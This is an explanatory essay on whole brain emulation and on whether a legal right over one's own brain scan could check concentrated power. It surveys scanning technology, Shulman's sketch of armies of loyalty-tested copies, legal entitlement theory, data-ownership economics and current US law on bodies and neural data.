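# Individual rights over one's own brain scan as a check on concentrated control

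## Brain scans, emulations and how control of them could concentrate power

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular person's brain on a computer, accurately enough that the model behaves as that person would. Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. A small scientific field has worked on the problem since, but no one has emulated a human brain.

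Emulations matter politically because they would be software, which can be copied. It takes decades to raise and train one good police officer or engineer, but anyone with an emulation of her and enough computers could run ten thousand copies at once. A government or company with the right emulations might then need very little cooperation from anyone else. One possible safeguard is a scan right, meaning each person's legal right to decide whether anyone may scan their brain and how anyone may use the scan and its copies. How much this right could achieve depends on what a scan is and what its owner could do with it.

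### From a preserved brain to a running copy

A brain scan is a stored record of a brain's structure and state from which somebody could build an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers work towards such a scan in animals. They first record how neurons fire in the living animal, since wiring alone does not determine how strongly each cell responds to the others. After the animal dies, they fix its brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image each section finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

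Modellers then write equations for each cell. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a unit that adds up incoming signals and fires past a threshold, while more elaborate ones model the ion channels in its membrane. If recordings from the living brain exist, modellers adjust the equations until the model reproduces them. Otherwise they must infer the missing values from the brain's structure, which leaves many values undetermined. This would probably be the case for a human brain, because no method can record every neuron in a large living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect none for the foreseeable future. Nobody knows which details beyond the wiring, such as hormones, receptor types and the non-neuronal cells around the neurons, a faithful model would need.

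Because the brain would have to be sliced, early scanning would probably be destructive, meaning that the biological person would not survive it. Scanners that work through the skull, such as MRI machines, cannot resolve individual neurons, let alone synapses. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reported a widely held view that the destructive route may become feasible first, and saw no non-invasive method of sufficient resolution on the horizon. Fixed tissue is also more practical to scan because it can be imaged over years. Destructive scanning complicates a right over one's own scan, because the person has to decide everything beforehand and cannot object afterwards.

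Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may copy the writer's style well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. Such a model could be enough for an employer who only wanted letters in Ann's style, but not for one who wanted to know what Ann would do in an unforeseen emergency.

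### How far the technology has come

The table sets out the position as Zanichelli and colleagues and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* record it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at synaptic resolution | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Feeding and grooming responses |
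| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Simulations at full scale with estimated wiring |

The mouse brain is the next large target, and estimates of the cost of mapping it have fallen steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at a further $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. The essay from Asimov Press gives about five years and $100 million. It attributes the lower figures to a polymer that swells tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can read it, protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and tracing software from Google that does much of the proofreading.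 Both estimates are forecasts. If cost rose in proportion to the number of neurons, which nobody has shown, the lower one would imply roughly $120 billion for a first human map, which a few states and a handful of companies could afford.

Copying an emulation would be far cheaper than scanning a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), but they allow only 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for running a model of a mouse brain. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which fits in a single rack of disks. This assumes simplified neurons, so a faithful emulation might need much more.

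The closest anyone has come to modelling a human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed, covering about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can handle a network with that many neurons, but it contained none of the researcher's memories.

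In March 2026 The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, stood by the word "uploaded". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something narrower. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simplified cells, and activity spreads along the mapped connections. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body and turns their activity into commands such as speed and direction. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each signal acts, and the model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

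Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the brain model merely switches on movements already present in the body model, so even random signals could pass for fly behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds that an upload would need one individual's memories or synaptic strengths, without which the result is a generic fly. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington put the worm's 302-neuron wiring between trainable networks, attached them to a virtual fly body, and trained the system until it walked. Walking therefore proves little about the brain in the middle. Reviewers at the journal eLife wanted a control with a random network in place of the worm's, and one noted that worm circuits do generate rhythms, so the result may not be pure nonsense. Eon's team also linked brain and body differently, so the study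 is stronger evidence against using behaviour as a test than against Eon's model.

People close to the company raised some of the sharpest doubts. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had urged it not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Andregg later conceded in an interview carried by TechYes that the work "isn't a perfect replica of a fly".

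Companies already sell preservation, the first step in the process. Nectome, an American startup, flushes the blood from the brain shortly after the heart stops, then pumps in fixatives to hold its structure in place and compounds that prevent ice from forming. Future Timeline (2026) describes the company's results in pigs, which had not yet passed peer review. In *Less Dead*, Nectome's founder, Song (2026), writes that the procedure must start within twelve minutes of death. Clients therefore have to be terminally ill, plan ahead and use medically assisted dying, which Oregon permits. In May 2026, Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) still described using the procedure on human clients as a plan. Early buyers could reserve a place from $20,000, according to *Nectome all that I know*, a visitor's report from April 2026.

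Nectome asks its clients two questions that bear directly on a scan right. The first is whether the company may use destructive uploading to revive them. Clients can refuse, or allow it only after a century or only once a thousand others have gone first and liked it. The second is what should happen to the body if Nectome is about to lose custody of it, for instance after a change of government. Clients can choose to have the body cremated rather than leave it preserved in unknown hands.

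Song says that the method keeps all the information revival would need, but nobody has yet read a memory out of a preserved brain. Discover's *Reviving a Preserved Human Brain May Sound Far-Fetched* reports a survey in which 334 American physicians gave ideal preservation a 25.5 per cent chance of allowing revival. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work in preservation, who on average gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation could ever revive somebody preserved by 2025. McKenzie and colleagues admit that practitioners are likely to be optimists. They also record a worry that a revived mind might run on a system whose controller does not have the mind's interests at heart.

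On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build what its organisers call a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Such a model learns to predict patterns in MRI and magnetic recordings. It would be a simulation in the sense above, not an emulation, because it contains no map of anyone's synapses.

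### Ann, her copies and their host

Suppose the technology works and a company scans the brain of Ann, a customs inspector who is good at her job and known for keeping her word. Ann is the source person, the biological person whose brain the scan records. The company is the host because it runs the computers. Each running emulation is a copy. Two copies start with the same childhood memories and contempt for bribes, but they will diverge if one spends a year on smuggling cases and the other on tariff forms.

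The host may prefer the copy with the smuggling experience, save its state, and start the next thousand copies from that file. A scan or saved state that a host chooses to copy many times is a template, and this one includes a year of experience that Ann never had. If the scanning was destructive, she was dead before the first copy ran. Whether the copies have rights of their own is a separate question.

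### From a tested copy to an army

The fullest account of how a host could turn such a file into power is Carl Shulman's short essay *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). It starts from the fact that a saved state has particular motives and loyalties, which every copy shares at the outset. Before relying on Ann's copies, a host could put some of them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the emulation software directly while they responded. One copy might be offered a bribe, and another ordered to fire on a crowd. Each trial can begin from the same file, so no copy remembers an earlier one, and the host can run thousands of trials, which no security service can do with a human recruit.

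Once a state has passed the loyalty tests, the host copies it. Shulman imagines billions of copies in an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with a copy assigned to watch each of the other residents. Experience would normally change the copies' values, so the host ends each one after a short period of work and replaces it with a fresh copy of the same state. If a job requires learning, the host can take a new snapshot after the learning and copy that, though it would be wise to repeat the loyalty tests.

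The copies have to accept being ended. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would make them willing to do this. Someone who believes that survival consists in continuing memories and character may regard being deleted, while a copy from the night before carries on, as no worse than forgetting an evening out. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so many times if other copies took up her commitments. The host could select for such attitudes and strengthen them by training. Shulman also expects competition to reward hosts that can delete tired copies and restart rested ones, since they would get more work from each computer, and wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. A country that banned the practice could soon become weaker than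 one that allowed it.

A ruler today depends on soldiers, clerks and police who can refuse, resign or leak. Ann's copies could do the same, but the host would have picked a template whose copies repeatedly did not do so in tests. Shulman's argument therefore depends heavily on the quality of the testing, which is open to doubt because tests cover only the situations that testers think of. All the copies start from one state, so they would share any weakness the tests missed, and an argument that persuaded one copy of Ann to mutiny might persuade the rest on the same day. Frequent resets reduce this danger but don't remove it, since each fresh copy is as open to the argument as the last. Shulman presents the essay as a brief sketch, and no experiments support it because there are no emulations to experiment on.

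Shulman thinks the same corps of copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Copies could also help states that distrust each other by forming a joint inspection team, with some contributed by each state. Every member could raise the alarm, and regular resets would keep the inspectors from carrying military secrets home. Shulman advises shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He leaves open who should do the selecting, and gives the people whose brains were scanned no say in it.

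## What the right would contain and why it might spread power

Once Shulman's host has Ann's scan, it never has to ask her for anything. A scan right would give her a legal say, but how much of one depends on the law, because the right is a bundle of separate powers and a legislature can grant some and leave out others.

### Eight powers

The table lists what a full scan right would contain, using Ann and the company that wants to copy her.

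| Power | What Ann could do with it | What the company could do if the law left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse scanning | Stop anyone from scanning her brain, before or after her death | Scan her brain once she has died in hospital |
| Hold or delete the scan | Keep the only file, or make the company erase it | Keep the file for decades after the contract ends |
| License each use | Allow customs work and forbid policing | Move the copies from the customs desk to the interrogation room |
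| Limit the number of copies | Allow fifty | Replace the entire customs service |
| Withdraw permission | Stop the copies if a new government takes over the company | Run them for the new government |
| Receive payment | Charge a fee, or a share of what the copies earn | Keep everything the copies earn |
| Inspect | Check how many copies run and what they do | Run five thousand and report fifty |
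| Sue | Ask a court to stop the company or award her money | Ignore all the other powers |

Suppose a law gives Ann only the powers to refuse and to receive payment. She names a good price and the company pays it. Five years later the company sells the file to an interior ministry that wants to run ten thousand copies of her as border guards. No court would hear a complaint from Ann, because she agreed to the scan and was paid. Now suppose the law gives her every power except inspection. She can formally limit the company to fifty copies, but the copies run inside its data centre, where nobody outside can tell fifty from five thousand. Her power to sue is then worth little, since she has no evidence.

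Of the eight, the power to refuse is probably the least controversial. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) concludes that the first candidates for emulation should be volunteers who know the risks and benefits as far as anyone then understands them. But agreeing to the procedure settles little about what comes later. The same paper describes an emulation that stops working on its project because it no longer sees the value, and leaves open whether terminating it would be ethical. A volunteer with the power to license each use could have specified in the licence whether termination was allowed, while one who could only accept or refuse the scan would have left that decision to the host.

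The law would also have to cover states that the host saved after the scan, since the template may be one saved long after it. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* describes how someone could find the moment when a person is at their intellectual or creative best, then repeatedly run that state for an hour on a new problem, with many copies working in parallel. If Ann's copy had such a moment eight months into the smuggling work, the company would build its template from that state. If the statute only let Ann delete "the scan", the company could keep using the later state.

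If the scanning destroyed Ann's brain, she could not withdraw permission, inspect a data centre or sue. For these powers to work, the law would have to give them to someone else, such as a trustee, a relative or the copies.

### Three kinds of protection

After choosing which powers the right includes, a legislature must decide how strongly to protect each one. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), which lawyers still use, sets out the choices. It uses "entitlement" for anything the law lets one person insist on against others, such as owning a cabbage patch or having a quiet street.

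Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. If a property rule protected Ann's scan, the company could do nothing without her agreement, and she could ask for any sum or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement as long as they pay a price set by the state. The company could then scan Ann against her wishes and pay what a tribunal thought a customs inspector's scan was worth, even if she would never have sold. An entitlement is inalienable if the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and seller. In that case, Ann could not sell her scan even if she wanted to.

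Most entitlements mix the three. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house against a neighbour who wants to buy it, a liability rule protects it against a government that takes it for public use, and the house is inalienable while he is drunk. A scan right could mix them too. Ann might sell licences at a price she chooses, collect a sum set by a court if the company overstepped one, and keep a power of withdrawal that no contract could take from her. Making only that power inalienable would be much milder than banning sales, because her copies could still work and she could still earn from them.

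A liability rule lets others take things without asking, but it can stop holdouts from blocking a sale that could benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed give the case of a town that wants a park on land with 1,000 owners. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, and the 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each, which comes to $10,000 a plot. Everyone could gain from the sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more. If enough of them do, the total passes $10 million and the park isn't built. A liability rule avoids this by having the state set the price.

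A company looking for a template can avoid this problem by turning to Bea if Ann asks too much, since it needs only one good inspector. The problem arises once the company has staffed every port with copies of Ann. If she then threatens to withdraw permission, she could demand nearly as much as it would cost to replace them all. A court might well prefer to award her money and let the copies keep working. Calabresi and Melamed point out that courts already do something similar when a nuisance, such as a polluting factory, is useful enough that they order compensation instead of shutting it down. If judges treated scans this way, Ann's veto would become a claim for damages just when the host depended on her most.

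A liability rule would be a poor check on concentrated power because a rich host could pay the official price as often as it liked. If the host were a government, the same state would both take the scan and decide what it owed.

Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for making things inalienable fit the problem better. One is that a sale can harm people outside the bargain. If a landowner sells to a polluter, all the neighbours suffer, but there are too many of them to organise and pay him not to sell. When the harm is clearly greater than the gain, forbidding the sale is the most efficient remedy. Ann's sale to a ministry that wants an obedient police force would likewise harm the people her copies policed, who have no part in the contract.

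The other reasons for banning sales mostly concern Ann herself. People sometimes bind themselves against later temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and citizens do the same collectively when they adopt a bill of rights. Lawmakers may also think they can judge a person's interests better than she can, or that letting people sell themselves would distress others too much. Calabresi and Melamed warn that every ban on selling makes some group richer and another poorer, and that this may be its real purpose. A ban on selling scans would cost the people with the most sought-after minds a great deal of money and protect the wages of those whom copies would otherwise replace, though both groups would presumably defend their positions on principle.

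### The argument in six premises

Here is the case for a scan right at its strongest:

1. Control of scans brings power. A host with a tested template can do without the cooperation of many people whom it would otherwise need.
2. The right makes each person's permission necessary. No host may scan Ann or run copies of her unless she agrees.
3. Refusal costs the host something. Without Ann, it must accept a worse template, pay more or wait longer.
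4. Holders keep and use the right. Few people sell it outright, sign it away under pressure or forget that they have it.
5. Holders can limit their permission and withdraw it. A licence for fifty customs inspectors stays a licence for fifty customs inspectors, and Ann can end it.
6. Someone can find unauthorised copies and stop them.

If all six are true, a host that wants an army or a civil service of copies must get and keep the agreement of the people it copies. A ruler today needs the continuing cooperation of soldiers and clerks. Copies chosen for their obedience would end that need, but the scan right would partly restore it, because Ann could still withdraw permission for her copies even if they would never rebel themselves. The right could also keep hosts in balance. If Ann can license her scan to three rival companies, none of them can have exclusive use of the best inspector.

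The argument depends on every premise. One permission is enough to make any number of copies, so a single agreement that Ann cannot limit or end is as good to the host as owning her scan. If nobody can detect unauthorised copies, the host doesn't need any agreement. Later sections test premises three to six, which concern how people and hosts would behave once the right existed. The other two depend on the technology and on how the law is drafted.

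The first premise draws most of its support from Shulman's account of an army grown from one file. *"Evicting" brain emulations*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reaches a similar view from economics. It argues that the capacity for political or violent action often goes with numbers, abilities and weapons more than with legal control of capital, so owners of capital would probably lose it unless they could make emulations obedient enough to sacrifice themselves. This makes obedient copies look very valuable. It is also a problem for anyone relying on a scan right, which is a form of legal control. A host that already commanded the largest force in the country could ignore the court that upheld Ann's claim, so the right would have to constrain hosts before any of them reached that position.

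The opposite doubt is that scans may never matter much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, and that they are not obviously more trustworthy. If so, a host could staff its ministries with AI systems and would not need Ann's scan. The essay argues that most of the value of investing in emulation lies in a narrow scenario, in which a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature and emulations also greatly reduce existential risk. Control of scans could bring power in other circumstances too, for instance if officials trusted a known person's judgement more than a machine's, but the first premise depends on emulations being worth having.

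The legislature would largely decide whether the right made permission necessary. A liability rule would remove the need for permission, and so would a national security exemption, which governments would have an obvious motive to add. Even a strict law would require Ann's permission only for copies of Ann. The people her copies governed would have no say unless the law separately gave them one.

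### What an economic model of data adds

No one has modelled a market in brain scans. The nearest formal work is *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020), on whether firms or consumers should own ordinary data, such as driving records and medical images. Data is nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. A hundred carmakers, for example, can train their software on the same million miles of driving. A scan is also nonrival, which is what makes an army of copies of one person possible.

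In the model, many firms each make a different product. Each unit a consumer buys generates one unit of data, and a firm's output equals its labour multiplied by its data raised to a small power. The working-paper version by Jones and Tonetti (2019) sets that power at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data directly raises its output by about 4 per cent. Firms can learn from their own customers' data and from a pooled bundle of everyone else's. Sharing is limited because consumers dislike having their data used and because selling data makes it easier for a competitor to replace the firm. If a firm sold all its data, its yearly risk of replacement would be 20 per cent.

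Jones and Tonetti then compare four arrangements. In the first, an imaginary planner does whatever is best for consumers overall. The welfare column shows how well off people are as a share of what the planner achieves, so 92.5 per cent is equivalent to permanently losing 7.5 per cent of consumption.

| Who decides | Data a firm uses from its own customers | Data that other firms use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
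| Planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Law bans sales between firms | 100% | 0% | about 40% |

Firms that own data use all of it themselves, because they don't bear the loss of privacy, and they sell little of it for fear of helping competitors. Consumers don't have that fear. *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti's summary for general readers, gives the example of Tesla drivers, who could sell their records to both Tesla and its rival Waymo. Consumers would sell slightly less data than a planner maximizing social welfare would want, because firms with some monopoly power pay too little for it. A ban on selling data does worst, because each firm then learns only from its own customers, however large the economy grows.

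Jones and Tonetti make clear that their percentages are illustrations. They vary the strength of privacy concerns, the importance of data and the threat of replacement, and find that consumer ownership usually does better. Firm ownership does better only where the threat of replacement is weak, and then by less than 1 per cent. But every version assumes that all firms benefit equally from data and that each firm's data is equally useful. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry.

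In the model, individual owners may spread a resource more widely than companies would, which supports the hope that Ann would license several hosts for her scan. The effect of her right to refuse also depends on whether she has a right to payment. Jones and Tonetti note that a law allowing consumers to block sales, while giving them no income from agreeing, could work much like a ban, since people who agreed would lose privacy and get nothing for it. Ann would have a similar reason to say no if the law let her refuse scanning but gave her no claim to payment.

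The result depends on an assumption that probably would not hold for a brain scan. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining were free and every promise binding, it would not matter for efficiency who first owned the data, because the parties would trade until it reached its best use. Jones and Tonetti assume that the theorem fails, and in particular that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm, either because the law forbids such contracts or because nobody could enforce them. With exclusive deals, they say, the outcome would be the same as when firms own the data. Ann could easily make an exclusive promise, because if the scanning destroyed her brain and the company held the only file, she would have nothing left to sell to anyone else. To get the benefit of the model, a legislature would have to void exclusive licences and perhaps require the company to give a copy of the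 file to whomever Ann had chosen.

Data in the model loses all its value at the end of each period, which keeps the mathematics simple and means firms must go back to consumers for more. A scan of Ann, however, would work as well in forty years as on the day the company made it, though some of her knowledge would be out of date. The company would need her agreement only once, and after that her only influence would be the power to withdraw it.

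A driving record is also worth little until a firm pools it with thousands of others, whereas one scan could supply a whole workforce. In the model, every consumer sells data and receives a little income. A market in scans might make a few hundred people very rich and leave everyone else with a right that no host wanted to buy. Jones and Tonetti's measure of welfare counts only consumption and privacy, so an arrangement could score 99.5 per cent even if it gave one company control of the police. Their dismal result for banning data sales is therefore weak evidence about a ban on selling scans, where the main benefit would be preventing anyone from building an army with them.

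The working paper has evidence both for and against the view that a company would respect the limits in a licence. It notes that owners can encrypt data and control it more tightly than ideas, which employees carry from job to job. But it also mentions the many firms in the news that had sold or used data in ways that contradicted their public statements.

In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) make a moral argument for individual ownership of something closer to a scan, an AI system that reproduces a person's knowledge and behaviour. They argue that the person should own this twin because it is built from their data, and that current law gives too much weight to whoever supplies the technology. Their reasoning seems to apply more strongly to an emulation, which would contain far more of Ann than any chatbot. It explains why she deserves control, but giving people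 that right might still not spread power.

### The first population and the security of computers

Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research advances. They think emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers are slow, because its effects would build up gradually. It may also be safer if scientists scan brains before they fully understand how brains work, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Eckersley and Sandberg describe this prediction as weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

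A larger first population could plausibly help by keeping any one template from becoming indispensable. If the only working emulation were of Ann, everything would depend on her character and on whoever held the file. With ten thousand people scanned, rival hosts could build on different people, and a weakness in one template would not affect the rest. A right over one's own scan might enlarge or shrink that population. Some people would volunteer only if they could change their minds later. Others would use the right to wait, as Nectome already lets its clients do. If most people waited, the early hosts would choose from a small group unusually willing to agree.

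Eckersley and Sandberg attach more weight to the security of computers. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take over processors. This partly supports a scan right, because someone who steals a copy of Ann needs machines to run her on, and secure machines would leave fewer places to do it. But the property right belongs to the company hosting the scan, and the defences that keep thieves out of its data centre would also keep out Ann's inspectors, unless the law or the design of the machines gave them a way in.

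The same uncertainty affects whether to publish the technology. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot. They see some reason to expect that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. With free software, many more organisations could become hosts, so Ann would have more than one company to bargain with, but anyone who stole her file would also have the software to run it.

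## What the law now gives a person over a brain scan

No legislature has yet given people a right over their own brain scans, so a court hearing a dispute over a scan today would have to apply laws written for corpses, medical records and consumer gadgets. This section applies those laws to a hypothetical case. Ann dies in California, having signed nothing about scanning, and a firm preserves her brain at her husband's request. Ten years later the firm runs short of money and sells the brain to a company in Texas, which slices and images it and starts to run copies of the scan.

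### Giving the brain away

Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law last rewritten in 2006. Under it, a person can choose while alive to donate their body or any part of it for transplantation, therapy, research or education. They can also sign a refusal, which stops anyone else from donating their body after their death. If they do neither, the decision passes first to whoever held their health-care power of attorney, then to their spouse, adult children and parents, in that order. A spouse who makes the gift may sign a form that says only "research", even if they have a dementia study in mind.

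Courts take a donor's own choice seriously. Orville Richardson had arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to freeze his head, but his brother and sister buried him instead. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court held that they had no right to override his choice and ordered them to cooperate in his exhumation. A refusal signed by Ann would therefore probably hold up well. But this deference to donors also protects the firm that received her brain, because relatives cannot take back a valid gift once it has taken effect.

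The rest of donation law gives Ann little protection. The model act bans buying and selling parts for transplantation or therapy but does not mention research, so the sale to the Texas company would not breach that ban. Federal rules on research with human subjects define a subject as a living individual, so no ethics board has to review the slicing. If Ann had signed a contract that ruled out scanning, as Nectome's clients can, her estate could sue the firm for breaking it, but not the Texas company, which never signed it.

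### Property in the body

Her husband might argue instead that the brain belonged to Ann and now belongs to him. The leading American case on that kind of claim is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had arranged before the operation to take pieces of the spleen for research and did not tell him. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles so that Golde could take blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. When Moore asked whether the samples had commercial value, Golde and his colleagues said they did not.

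Golde had meanwhile grown a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. Golde received rights to 75,000 shares in one company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. A second company, Sandoz, added $110,000. The court had to assume these allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether they would entitle Moore to a trial.

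The court held that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests. A doctor who asks for consent to a procedure must reveal any research or financial stake that might affect his judgement, even if the patient needs the operation. But Moore could not sue for conversion, the legal wrong of interfering with somebody else's property.

The majority of the Supreme Court of California gave three reasons for doubting that Moore still owned his cells. No earlier court had recognised such a claim. State law regulated how laboratories must dispose of excised cells, and the majority thought this "drastically limits a patient's control over excised cells". The patented cell line was also factually and legally distinct from the cells taken from Moore. The majority feared that allowing the claim would discourage useful research, because conversion does not require fault, so a laboratory that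 received a sample in good faith could owe damages to a patient it had never heard of. They preferred to leave any change to lawmakers, and believed that the duty to disclose protected patients well enough. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, replied that restricting some uses of tissue does not abolish all the others. He thought Moore should at least have had the right to do with his own cells whatever the defendants did with them.

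*Moore* would help Ann's husband very little. The duty to disclose arises from the relationship between doctor and patient. The court found that the university, the other researcher and both companies had no such relationship with Moore, so he could hold them liable only through Golde's conduct. The Texas company never treated Ann. The court also accepted that a doctor who studies a patient's cells does not impair the patient's interests if he had no research plans when he recommended the procedure. By that reasoning, if the company had no plans for emulation when it preserved Ann's brain, scanning it ten years later would not impair her interests either. And if a cell line is legally distinct from the cells, the company will argue that its software is legally distinct from the fixed tissue.

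A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2007, in a dispute over prostate samples at Washington University in St Louis. When William Catalona, the surgeon who had collected many of the samples, moved to another university, thousands of patients signed letters asking for their tissue to be sent to him. The court held that the university owned the samples. The consent forms let patients withdraw from the research, but the court read this as a right to stop taking part, not a right to decide where the tissue went. If courts treated scans in the same way, Ann could prevent new scans by withdrawing permission, but the old file would stay where it was.

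A 1993 ruling by a California appeals court could also help her husband. The court held that a dead man's frozen sperm was property in his estate, largely because he had kept the authority to decide whether anyone would use it for reproduction. Ann's husband could argue that a brain from which somebody can start a new copy of her is more like frozen sperm than like a diseased spleen. No court has considered this argument, and a Texas court would not have to follow the California ruling.

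### The brain of Henry Molaison

Institutions have already fought over Henry Molaison's brain and the images of it. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories after epilepsy surgery in 1953, and scientists studied him until he died in 2008. MIT (2016), where his main researcher Suzanne Corkin worked, states that he donated his brain to the university and Massachusetts General Hospital. KPBS's *The Battle Over One Of The Most Studied Brains In Science* reports that his court-appointed guardian signed the donation form. MIT maintains that the court appointed the guardian properly, after giving notice of a hearing and providing Molaison with a lawyer.

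The two institutions gave custody of the brain to the University of California San Diego, where the anatomist Jacopo Annese froze it and cut it into 2,401 slices while hundreds of thousands of people watched online. His team photographed the surface of the frozen block at every cut and combined the pictures into a three-dimensional model (LaFee, 2014). Annese wanted an "open-source brain".

Corkin and Annese then fell out. MIT says they disagreed about sharing the tissue and images with other scientists. Annese told KPBS that Corkin could not let go of control, and recalled her telling a meeting of officials, "we own the brain". He saw no scientific or practical reason to move the brain. These accounts come from opposing parties and differ over motive, but they agree on the outcome. The institutions reached a settlement, the brain went to the University of California Davis, and a committee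 of scientists from five institutions took charge of distributing the tissue. MIT and the hospital kept no special access. *The analysis of H.M.'s brain* (Amaral, Augustinack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the brain has since moved to a permanent archive at Boston University under a new steering committee.

Molaison's relatives and guardian take no part in the settlement in either account. The institutions that bargained over his brain all held it or had once held it, and they settled without needing a court to decide who owned it. The committee gave wider access than the original donation had, which suggests that institutions can limit one another's control even when the donor has no say. But scientists who wanted to study the tissue had good reasons to share it, and a company with a valuable template would have fewer.

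The tissue and the pictures also ended up in different places. After the brain left San Diego, Annese resigned from the university and set up a non-profit organisation, which still had a digital map of the brain on its website in 2016. Nobody could emulate Molaison from those pictures, because each slice is 70 micrometres thick, about a thousand times thicker than the sections that researchers cut to trace synapses. Ann's husband would have far more at stake, and even if he won back what remained of her brain, the company would still have the file.

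### Laws on neural data

Data protection law looks more promising because it concerns files. The table covers two questions about each law that might apply to the company's images.

| Law | Does it cover a structural scan of dead tissue? | Does it protect the dead? |
|---|---|---|
| California's consumer privacy act, as amended in 2024 | No, only measured activity | No express protection |
| Colorado's privacy act, as amended in 2024 | Only if the scan serves to identify someone | No express protection |
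| HIPAA, the American medical privacy rules | Probably, if a hospital or insurer holds it | For 50 years |
| Chile's constitution, as amended in 2021 | Uncertain | Untested |
| The European Union's data protection regulation | Yes, if the person is alive | No, but member states may add protection |
| UNESCO's Recommendation of 2025 | Probably | Unclear, and the text is not binding |

California's governor signed the state's amendment in September 2024. According to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024), it defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information". A scan of fixed tissue would fall outside this definition, because the company would be photographing membranes and synapses in tissue that has no activity to measure. Any firing patterns the company later worked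 out from the wiring would also fall outside it, because nobody measured them.

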